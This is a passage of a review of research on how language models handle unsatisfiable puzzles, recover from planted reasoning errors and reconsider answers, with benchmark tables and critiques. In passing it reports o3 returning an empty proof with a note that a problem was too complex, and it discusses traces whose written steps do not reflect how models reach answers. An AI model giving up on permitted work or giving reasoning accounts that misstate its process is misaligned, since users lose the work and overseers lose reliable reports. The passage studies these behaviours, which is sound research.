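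| Model | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 72.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 | 50.0 |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3 | 39.3 | 53.3 |

Most models leaned towards answering SAT, but the two DeepSeek models leaned slightly towards UNSAT. R1 and o4-mini had almost the same overall score, but R1 missed fewer contradictions and reported more that didn't exist.

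Proving that a puzzle has no solution probably takes less search than Wei and colleagues suggest. They suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because they often require a search through every possible assignment. In one of their examples, Carol performs in rock, and if she does, Bob performs in jazz. But Bob performs in jazz only if Alice does, and Alice doesn't. Following these conditions leads to the contradiction without any guessing.

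The average puzzle also has about 36 variables but only 21 clauses. Any unsatisfiable formula contains a contradictory set with more clauses than variables, so a contradiction among 21 clauses can involve at most 20 variables. Many decisions in the story are therefore irrelevant to the contradiction, and a model may fail because it can't find the few conditions that matter. The published version of *SATBench* lists omitted conditions among the systematic errors, along with a bias towards SAT.

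GPT-4o also judged whether the reasoning of five leading models supported their correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles, but gave both the right verdict and a valid assignment on only 46.1%. On unsatisfiable puzzles, it gave the right verdict on 66.4%, and both the right verdict and reasoning that supported it on 61.1%. The corresponding figures for o4-mini were 95.0% and 73.2% on satisfiable puzzles, and 83.6% and 74.1% on unsatisfiable ones.

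Some correct SAT verdicts were clearly not backed by a solution. But the judge held these verdicts to a stricter standard than explanations of a contradiction, which only had to reflect the cause accurately. For SAT, it checked the assignment against every clause and treated any variable the model hadn't mentioned as false, so a sound answer could fail. The figures therefore don't show that models reason better about unsatisfiable puzzles.

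SATBench controls difficulty by the number of clauses. In *Beyond Clause Count*, Jiang and Cai (2026) argue that the difficulty of the proof also matters. They found large differences in accuracy between types of Tseitin formula (the parity problems described earlier) with the same number of clauses, and that overall accuracy often hid a strong preference for one verdict. According to Verma, however, the types also differed in number of variables, input length and clause length, so proof difficulty may not explain the differences in accuracy.

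*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses 2-SAT problems with controlled contradictions. In 2-SAT, "not A or B" means that A implies B, so a designer can build a contradiction as a cycle of implications from A to not A and back. In the four-clause formula, A implies B, B implies not A, not A implies B, and B implies A. A designer can lengthen the cycle to test how far a model can follow it.

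None of these verdicts guarantees a valid proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) instead requires proofs that a program can check, including proofs about Tseitin formulas. This rules out lucky guesses but adds other ways to fail. On one problem, o3 returned an empty proof with a note that the problem was too complex. In another proof, Grok-4 inserted "Wait" and a remark about which branch it was in, without marking the text as a comment. Such a remark would be harmless or even useful in an ordinary trace, but it isn't valid in a formal proof.

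### Puzzles that contradict themselves

In all the tests so far, the model is asked whether a solution exists. But a person who sets a puzzle usually implies that it has one, and a model might then force an answer instead of reporting that the rules conflict. The scores on Apple's impossible river crossings don't show whether the models forced an answer or reported the conflict.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built a test with 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems. To make a maze unsolvable, they blocked a junction that every route had to use, then confirmed with a program that no route remained. The test also includes networks in which the solver must visit every point exactly once, and Hitori puzzles, in which the solver shades repeated numbers in a grid. A language model inserted contradictions into problems from AIME, an American mathematics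 competition, and the researchers checked the test set by hand.

The table gives the percentage of solvable problems answered correctly, followed by the percentage of unsolvable ones recognised. GPT-5.1 ran at low reasoning effort.

| Problem | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.1 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 94.0 / 94.0 | 98.0 / 77.5 | 14.0 / 50.0 |
| Visit every point and return | 100.0 / 98.0 | 83.5 / 94.0 | 8.3 / 82.0 |
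| Visit every point | 100.0 / 90.0 | 84.0 / 96.0 | 50.0 / 86.0 |
| Hitori | 98.0 / 100.0 | 70.0 / 86.0 | 6.0 / 12.0 |
| Hard mazes | 96.0 / 91.0 | 98.0 / 98.0 | 86.0 / 94.0 |
| AIME | 95.0 / 21.2 | 85.0 / 40.3 | 61.7 / 42.5 |

Gemini 3 recognised at least 90% of the unsolvable examples of every puzzle, but only 21.2% of the altered mathematics problems. This may be because a model can often calculate an answer to a mathematics problem without using the condition that conflicts with the others, but can't complete a route through a blocked maze without breaking a rule.

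The training method in the same study rewards models for producing an "unsolvable" label. If the test prompts also explained this label, models were told that a problem might have no solution. High scores would then show that they can recognise an impossible puzzle, but not that they would check whether a puzzle presented as ordinary can be solved. *HardcoreLogic* (Liang et al., 2025) also includes unsolvable versions of familiar puzzles. It reports large drops in accuracy across the whole benchmark, but most of the difficulty came from making puzzles more complex.

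A model's success rate at recognising unsolvable problems means little without its score on solvable ones. Before further training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B labelled 85.6% of the unsolvable easy mazes correctly, but it solved none of the 100 solvable ones. Peng and colleagues then trained it with a penalty for calling solvable problems unsolvable. On a puzzle that requires visiting every point in a network and returning to the start, its recognition of unsolvable networks rose from 28.0% to 88.0%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 22.9% to 20.8%.

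The larger Qwen3-4B's recognition of unsolvable problems rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. A growing tendency to answer "unsolvable" could not explain both gains. The researchers also found that models didn't learn to recognise unsolvable problems unless the training included some.

Reporting a contradiction is also easier than finding the rules responsible for it. Some questions in *HyperLogic* ask for a set of rules that cannot all hold, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. In the four-clause formula, the answer would be all four clauses. Seven models averaged 15.3% on these questions, the lowest accuracy for any question type in the benchmark, and access to a logic library didn't raise it.

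## Recovering from a false step

To study how a model revises a false deduction, researchers need traces that contain one. Finding natural examples is slow because someone has to check every step of many traces. Many researchers therefore plant an error by altering one step of a trace, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. They know where the error is, so they can see whether the model recovers. Most of these tests give the model no hint that anything is wrong, unlike the state checks in *FINEREASON*.

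### Noticing, correcting and answering

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, give an example in which Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and another friend takes half of the total. The correct trace adds 42 and 14 to get 56, which leaves Mark with 28. When the researchers changed the sum to 54 and let GPT-4o-mini continue, it halved 54 and answered 27.

That response is the first row of the table. The other rows are invented examples that illustrate how a model can notice an error, correct the step and answer correctly in different combinations.

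| Continuation after "42 + 14 = 54" | Notices the error | Corrects the step | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half of 54 is 27." Answer: 27 | no | no | no |
| "That sum looks wrong. 42 + 14 = 54, and half is 27." Answer: 27 | yes | no | no |
| "Wait, 42 + 14 is 56. Half of 56 is 26." Answer: 26 | yes | yes | no |
| "Wait, 42 + 14 is 56. Half of 56 is 28." Answer: 28 | yes | yes | yes |
| "He has 14 + 42 = 56 buttons, and half is 28." Answer: 28 | not visibly | yes | yes |
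| "Half of 54 is 27." Answer: 28 | not visibly | no | yes |

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, often found the outcome in the last row, a correct answer after a wrong trace. They started each trace with a passage containing an arithmetic error written by GPT-5. Three of their models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were smaller models trained on its output. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, these three corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, the trace reached a wrong result but the answer given after it was correct. Qwen3-4B corrected the trace more often, in 42.7% of cases, and corrected only the answer in another 20.1%.

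The models might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again in the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and separately by making the answer begin with a reference to the earlier thinking. Some answers were still right after a wrong trace, so the researchers conclude that models can detect an error without mentioning it. Final accuracy therefore overstates how often these models correct their written reasoning, and counting visible corrections misses many recoveries.

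### Recovery in conventional models

Conventional models can also recover from planted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The original model continued as if it had written the altered text. In a second version, all the models continued from altered openings that another model had written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

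| Model | No alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Only R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, yet Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B solved over 40% of the problems after an alteration. On the harder MATH-500 problems, they solved 52% and 54%, not far behind QwQ's 62%. This counts against the view that only reasoning models revise. Silver and colleagues suggest that reasoning training amplifies an ability that strong models already have. But the three smallest models seldom recovered on GSM8K, and R1 was far ahead of all the other models.

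QwQ did much worse when it continued from another model's opening. Silver and colleagues read these responses and found that QwQ often didn't start its usual self-checking when the opening was in an unfamiliar style.

Some of these errors are easy to repair because the question still contains the correct information. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text gave 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and recalculated. It only had to compare one number with the question, whereas a solver who has misread a clue may have to trace the error back from a conflict that appears many steps later.

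Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 newer models on GSM8K with five kinds of damage, using 100 problems for each. The table gives average accuracy.

| Damage | Intact solution (%) | Damaged solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 96.4 | 78.4 |
| A switch of units, such as minutes to seconds | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4 | 93.5 |
| Missing steps | 95.2 | 93.0 |
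| Irrelevant extra text | 97.8 | 97.4 |

Wrong calculations did the most harm, mainly to small models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22% and GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't get worse.

The other kinds of damage provide less evidence about revision. Missing steps and irrelevant text don't require the model to withdraw anything, and the false equation appears next to the correct one. Switching units leaves the quantity unchanged, and some of the questions don't specify a unit, so a few answers marked wrong may be correct amounts in seconds.

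In the printed examples, models refer to the damaged text as "the partial solution". Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, wrote that the partial solution had a typo and then recalculated. The models may therefore have treated the errors as someone else's, which could make them easier to correct.

### The same error from the model or a user

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this directly by placing identical errors either in the model's own response or in a user's message. The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, 1,313 GSM8K solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with genuine errors by other models. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

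blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when an error is in the user's message, but 30% of the time when the error is in its own output, its blind spot is 50%. The average blind spot for 14 conventional models was 64.5%. These models could often correct the same error in a user's message, so many of their failures weren't due to a lack of knowledge.

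Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the reasoning model R1's 90.8%. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. Silver and colleagues suggest that conventional models have an ability they don't always use, and these gains support that view. But every solution in the test contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct step.

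The comparison also changes whether the model has to respond to the error. It has to reply to an error in a user's message, but it can stop after a complete wrong answer of its own, as it does in Tsui's example of 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of starting a new turn.

Training data may explain the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several collections of training examples. The typical example for conventional models had none, while the medians in two collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

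Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. But a model can have a small blind spot and still fail often. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had almost no blind spot on the genuine errors, yet it reached the right answer in only 49.1% of cases when the error was the user's and 48.9% when the error was its own.

### Damage to a long trace

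Reasoning models write much longer traces, so an error can come early or late. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tests nine of them on their own traces, cut off at five points between 10% and 90% of the original length. The researchers then did one of seven things:

- added a correct step by another model
- reworded the whole trace so far
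- inserted random characters into the last step
- replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- added a wrong step
- inserted a made-up mathematical fact
- replaced the last step with the start of reasoning about something else

Each model continued each damaged trace eight times, and the researchers counted the model as robust on that trace if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models were close to perfect. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early damage did more harm than late damage. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

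The conditions were favourable for recovery because the test used only problems that all the models had already solved, and each wrong step came after reasoning that had led to a correct answer. By 90% of the way through that reasoning, a model may also have already written the answer.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by inserting whole traces that a weaker model had written on its way to a wrong answer. Models distilled from R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters then did much worse than when they started from scratch. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped considerably, but they still did worse than from scratch. The models were also worse at judging whether such a trace was correct than at solving the problem themselves. Recovering from one wrong step in a sound trace is therefore weak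 evidence that a model can recover when most of its reasoning is wrong.

Rewording was the most consistently harmful change in the study by von Recum and colleagues, even though it kept the meaning. The reworded text had fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in undamaged traces, compared with about 8% after rewording. Rewording only the first tenth of a trace also made traces about 60% shorter for four of five models.

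Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery, but a more direct test only partly supports this. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of robust traces by less than one percentage point, wherever the step came. The gain was larger, at 7 to 21 points, when "Wait" came after the start of unrelated reasoning. But most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left little room for improvement.

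Recovery also made traces longer. A wrong step increased their length by 58% on average, but most of the increase came from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces grew about fivefold after every kind of damage and even after a correct step. Without that model, the average increase was 16% after a wrong step and 6% after a correct one. A paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened traces by at least 53% for every model.

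### Planted and natural errors

A planted error can look out of place. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, the altered trace gives 9 × 4 as 15, which a capable model would be very unlikely to write. A natural error is a step that the model generated as plausible, so it may well accept the same step when it checks. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their planted errors may have been unusually easy to correct.

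Earlier results fit this explanation. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in traces by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three models recovered more often when a number was 101 too large than when it was 1 too large. GPT-4 also recovered more often from a number miscopied from earlier text than from a wrong calculation. It recovered least often when the wrong result appeared again later in the trace. In a constraint puzzle, a false deduction that later steps keep reusing could therefore be especially hard to withdraw.

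Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and four-by-four Sudokus. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by a statement that the model had made a mistake and then by the correct step. They tested the models on new planted errors and on natural errors made by versions trained only on correct solutions.

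The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of its natural errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct.

For multiplication, the program that planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly, so the natural errors weren't simply of a kind missing from the training data. Wu and colleagues conclude that models learned to correct errors where the program put them, but not where the models tend to make them.

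The Sudokus never required guessing, because some empty cell always had only one possible digit. Half of the planted errors were illegal moves. The other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible digit, so the digit might have been right. In that case, the model had to notice that the step didn't follow from the grid, much as clue 2 doesn't put Ben second in the talk puzzle.

Natural errors also tend to occur on harder problems, which may explain part of the difference. Phan and colleagues found that, without planted errors, at most 1.9% of GSM8K attempts had a wrong trace and a right answer. This share was low partly because few natural traces were wrong. Among those that were, about 5% to 11% still led to the right answer. That is far below the rate for planted errors, but many of the planted errors were in problems the model would otherwise have solved.

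Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% blind spot therefore doesn't measure the share of natural errors that a model could correct if it looked again.

### Auditing natural steps with a solver

*LogicTrack* avoids planted errors by checking each step as the model writes it. A language model separates the step into the premises it uses, any unstated background knowledge, and its conclusion, then translates these into formal logic. The step is valid if a solver finds that the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false.

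Suppose the first two clues of the talk puzzle are that Ana speaks first and Ben speaks some time after her, and a model concludes from them that Ben is second. The solver checks this by adding "Ben is not second" to the two clues. It finds no contradiction, because Ben could be third or fourth, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

In *LogicTrack*, a valid conclusion gets full marks for logic, and one that contradicts the premises gets none. Undecided conclusions get partial credit, because the solver may have failed to prove something true. "Ben is second" would probably fall into this group, since the two clues neither prove nor disprove it. Another score measures whether the premises come from the problem. If the combined score is too low, the model receives an explanation of the failure and rewrites the step.

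The method was tested with seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems, mostly about whether a conclusion follows from given statements. A failed check didn't always mean a false step. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, Gemini 2.5 answered 79% correctly although 76% of its steps failed verification. With backtracking, the share of failed steps fell to 28%, but accuracy also fell slightly, to 78%. Many of the rewritten steps were probably easier to verify rather than more correct. On another set, ProofWriter, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 54% to 80%, so the checks also helped correct real errors.

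The researchers then used the rejected steps to train models to backtrack without the solver. Each of about 6,000 examples contained correct steps, a flawed step written by a model, a backtracking marker, and a verified continuation. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68% accuracy after this training, compared with about 57% both without help and with the solver checking its steps. This approach avoids the artificial errors that Wu and colleagues found limiting.

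In a comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, training with the backtracking examples led to a larger share of verified steps on every set of problems than training without them, which suggests that the examples themselves were useful. This doesn't show how often the trained model correctly withdrew a step. The published training formula also rewards the model for reproducing the flawed step, whereas Wu and colleagues excluded planted errors from what the model learned to write. In the training examples, the backtracking marker comes immediately after the flawed step, so the model doesn't practise tracing a conflict back to a mistake made much earlier.

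### Errors that surface later

Researchers have rarely tested models with planted errors in constraint puzzles. Silver and colleagues tried ZebraLogic in an earlier version of their experiment, which introduced errors differently, but the results were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues checked only whether a model recognised a Sudoku error in the next step and corrected it in the one after. Tsui found an average blind spot of 62.8% on tasks that included logical deduction and tracking objects. None of these studies measures what happens when a conflict appears many steps after its cause.

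Results from arithmetic may not carry over to other tasks. Von Recum and colleagues also tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a given solution. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 succeeded on 89.4% of arithmetic problems but only 31.4% of logical deduction problems. The drop was smaller for o3, from 91.0% to 82.7%. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) used visual puzzles with errors planted in their solutions and found that models often marked an earlier, valid step as wrong when the mistake was in the final answer.

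A test of delayed conflicts could plant the talk puzzle's false conclusion that Ben is second and have the model continue from there. The conflict would appear only when the model placed Dev last. In larger puzzles, a designer could use a solver to vary the number of deductions between the planted error and the first conflict. The designer could check whether the model withdrew the false conclusion and everything that depended on it. The planted errors would be more realistic if they came from the model's own failed attempts.

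In a nine-by-nine Sudoku from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B filled 12 of 45 empty cells correctly, then put a 2 in a row that already had one and carried on. The reasoning version filled 28 cells correctly and tried to backtrack, but failed to keep track of which cells it had changed. This is one puzzle, but it fits the evidence from *ARBOR* that Qwen3-8B seldom detected its own false deductions.

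*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses a program to handle part of the backtracking for a model solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. When the model signals a backtrack, it names the step to return to. The program then deletes everything after that step, so the failed branch's conclusions are no longer in the model's context. It also inserts a short note with the reason for the failure, the first move of the failed branch and the move that broke a rule.

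## Whether visible reconsideration changes the answer

A model that recovers from a planted error has clearly revised its reasoning. An ordinary trace is harder to judge, because a model can write "wait", recheck its answer several times and still keep it. Researchers first studied this by prompting models to review their earlier answers. Later studies examined the reconsideration that reasoning models write unprompted and what happens inside a model when it backtracks.

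### Asking for a second attempt

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Some earlier experiments had looked more promising because the experimenters used the correct answer to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

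In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), Stechly and co-authors had GPT-4 attempt graph colouring problems repeatedly. GPT-4 was bad at colouring graphs and no better at judging whether a colouring was valid. Further attempts helped when a separate program checked each one, but the content of the program's feedback made little difference. Results improved mostly because more attempts gave GPT-4 more chances to produce a correct colouring, which the program could then recognise.

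Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (*Illusions of reflection*, 2025) checked whether a second attempt breaks the same rule as the first. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models had to invent four new questions in half of the sessions, and find four existing trick questions that weren't already part of the test in the other half.

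Three language models judged each question, and a single rejection was enough to fail it. The researchers then told the model being tested which questions had failed, had it explain why and write advice for itself, and let it try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 85.4% broke the same kind of rule as before. If the violations had been random draws from those the models usually committed, the expected figure would have been 74.7%.

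Weatherhead and colleagues' conclusion that the gains came largely from having another chance fits only one of the two tasks. When the models invented questions, 17% of their first attempts were valid, and the pass rates imply that they fixed about 13% of the failures on each retry. When they looked for existing questions, 29% of first attempts were valid, and they fixed about 44% of the failures. That 44% is too high for fresh guesses. The models' own advice may not explain it either, because retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of advice. Knowing which questions had failed may have been enough.

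In one printed example, the model o4-mini repeated its mistake. It proposed a riddle about lily pads that double in area each day and wrote that the riddle wasn't part of the test, although it is. On its second attempt, it proposed the same riddle with the same justification.

Reasoning models showed no advantage over conventional models. The table of results for each model implies an average gain of about 22 percentage points for both groups, although the text reports different gains for the reasoning models. The judges agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa = 0.54).

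### Reconsideration after a first answer

Reasoning models often recheck an answer without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, ranging in size from 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered questions from five mathematics sets, including two years of the AIME competition and the easier Math500.

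Kang and colleagues used a language model to mark the lines in each trace that give an answer to the problem, and a program to check whether each answer was right. They call the text between two successive answers a reflection, and sort reflections into five types.

| Answer before | Answer after | Label |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | confirmatory |
| wrong | the same wrong answer | confirmatory |
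| wrong | right | corrective |
| wrong | a different wrong answer | neither |
| right | wrong | neither |

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the first answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected it. Final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. Kang and colleagues write that the text after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, though the range calculated from their published averages is 15% to 41%.

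These figures make correction look rarer than it is, because a model can't correct an answer that is already right. A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later corrects. The next table estimates this for Qwen3-8B by dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong. The result is a net figure, because right answers that the model changed to wrong ones reduce the gain.

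| Problem set | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Wrong first answers repaired, net (%) | Tokens after first answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2 | 26 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 9 | 23 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 14 | 34 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28 | 31 |
| Math500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67 | 48 |

Qwen3-8B corrected two thirds of its wrong first answers on Math500 but almost none on AIME 2024. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, shows the same contrast. A wrong answer to an easy problem is more likely to be a slip that the model can catch by rechecking, while a wrong answer to a hard one may come from a method that the model can't improve on.

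However, some of the repairs on Math500 may not be real. In a sample, human checkers accepted 94% of the answers the language model had marked. If it mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the trace would appear to start with a wrong answer and then correct it. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on Math500 counted as wrong, so a few such mistakes could make a large difference. The checkers also saw only the marked answers, so they couldn't tell how many the language model had missed.

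Besides comparing first and final answers in completed traces, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found an answer in its trace. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the traces became 29.9% shorter. This 3.8-point loss is consistent with the comparison, in which Qwen3-8B's final answers were 3.5 points more accurate than its first ones. In another version, a second small model predicted from each problem whether reconsideration would help, and if so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third answer. This reduced the loss to 2.9 points and still used 24.5% fewer tokens than the full traces.

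Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) later found similar repetition outside mathematics in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They examined about 3,000 traces from each of three open models with 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Between 84% and 89% of the traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model typically proposed five to nine times. The study kept only traces that reached a final answer within the token limit, so it left out cases in which a model kept changing its answer until it ran out of tokens.

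### What training on reconsideration teaches

It is unclear why models improve when they train on traces full of reconsideration if it so rarely corrects an answer. Kang and colleagues investigated this with traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each trace after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the set with the longest covered only 3,405.

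Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning traces that contained different numbers of answers. With traces generated by Qwen3-8B, models trained on six answers per trace scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for the other 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points, of which corrections contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces contain several routes to the same answer, and that training on them helps a model solve new problems on the first try. They don't test this explanation separately.

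The traces in that experiment mostly confirmed a right answer, so they may have been poor examples for learning to correct wrong ones. A second experiment used about 6,000 problems, each with two traces, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. The researchers varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0% to 100%. After training, the chance that a wrong answer would be followed by a right one was 5.0% to 5.9% for Llama and 3.6% to 4.6% for Qwen, and it didn't rise with the share of corrective traces.

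Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in the two models that Kang and colleagues tested before and after it. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution from later corrections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

### Repairs before the first answer

These figures cover only what happens after a model has given a complete answer. Suppose a model working on the talk puzzle wrongly places Ben second, withdraws that placement and what followed from it, and then gives the correct order. The model has fully revised a false deduction, but Kang and colleagues' method would record a correct first answer and no correction.

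In a constraint puzzle, most useful revision should happen before the first answer, since a model usually has no answer to propose until the grid is full. In a mathematics problem, a model can also withdraw intermediate results before giving its first answer. *First Try Matters* therefore shows that models seldom change a finished answer, but it does not show that they seldom revise.

The same limit applies to the training results. A model might give better first answers because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it repairs more of them before it answers. Kang and colleagues found that the reasoning before the first answer stayed about the same length whichever training set they used. This is some evidence against a large increase in early repairs, but a model could repair more mistakes without writing more.

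Cheng and colleagues also note that models may backtrack while working towards an answer, but they study only the points just after the model gives one. The *ARBOR* study followed intermediate deductions and found that Qwen3-8B seldom noticed when its own were false.

### Whether the words reflect the computation

The evidence so far depends on reading the trace, the text a model writes before its answer, as a record of what the model concluded and when. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that writing this text makes models more accurate, but they object to reading it as an account of how a model reached its answer. They argue that researchers should call it "intermediate tokens" rather than reasoning or thinking.

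Kambhampati and colleagues argue against treating the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's researchers reported in R1's traces as a sign of insight. A person who says "aha" may have had a sudden insight, but in their view a language model has no such internal state to change, and writing "aha" only adds one more token to its context. They also point out that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing forces the text before it to be valid.

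Kambhampati and colleagues take their main experimental evidence from *Beyond Semantics*, in which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps taken by a standard search program called A*, and the resulting path. In some training sets, the researchers paired each maze with the trace for a different one. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the models found correct paths about as well after training on swapped traces as on correct ones. They did worse only when the training set mixed the two. Further training with rewards improved the paths without making the traces more valid.

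Valmeekam and colleagues changed the traces directly, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation between valid traces and right answers. It shows that a transformer can learn to solve a problem while writing steps unrelated to it. But the models were trained for one task in a fixed format, and a general reasoning model may use its written steps differently.

The planted-error experiments suggest that general models use their written reasoning at least partly when they answer. Planted errors made wrong answers more common, but some models often still answered correctly after a wrong trace.

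*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025) uses a "true thinking score" to estimate how much each reasoning step causally affects the final answer. Across eleven models, steps that affected the answer were interleaved with steps that barely did, which the paper calls decorative. In Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, over 30% of the steps on the MATH problems had a score of 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance.

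A low score doesn't prove that a step is useless. When a model rechecks a correct deduction, the answer probably won't change, but the same check might have changed it if the deduction had been wrong. The confirmatory reflections in *First Try Matters* raise the same problem. To distinguish a check that can't catch errors from one that had no error to catch, a researcher would have to plant an error before the check and see whether the model caught it.

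Researchers mostly can't study the strongest models this way, because the developers don't publish the raw traces. Researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* acknowledged that negative findings from smaller open models may not apply to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the faults Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have. His reply addresses how well models solve puzzles, but not whether their traces describe how they solve them.

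### Revision without written text

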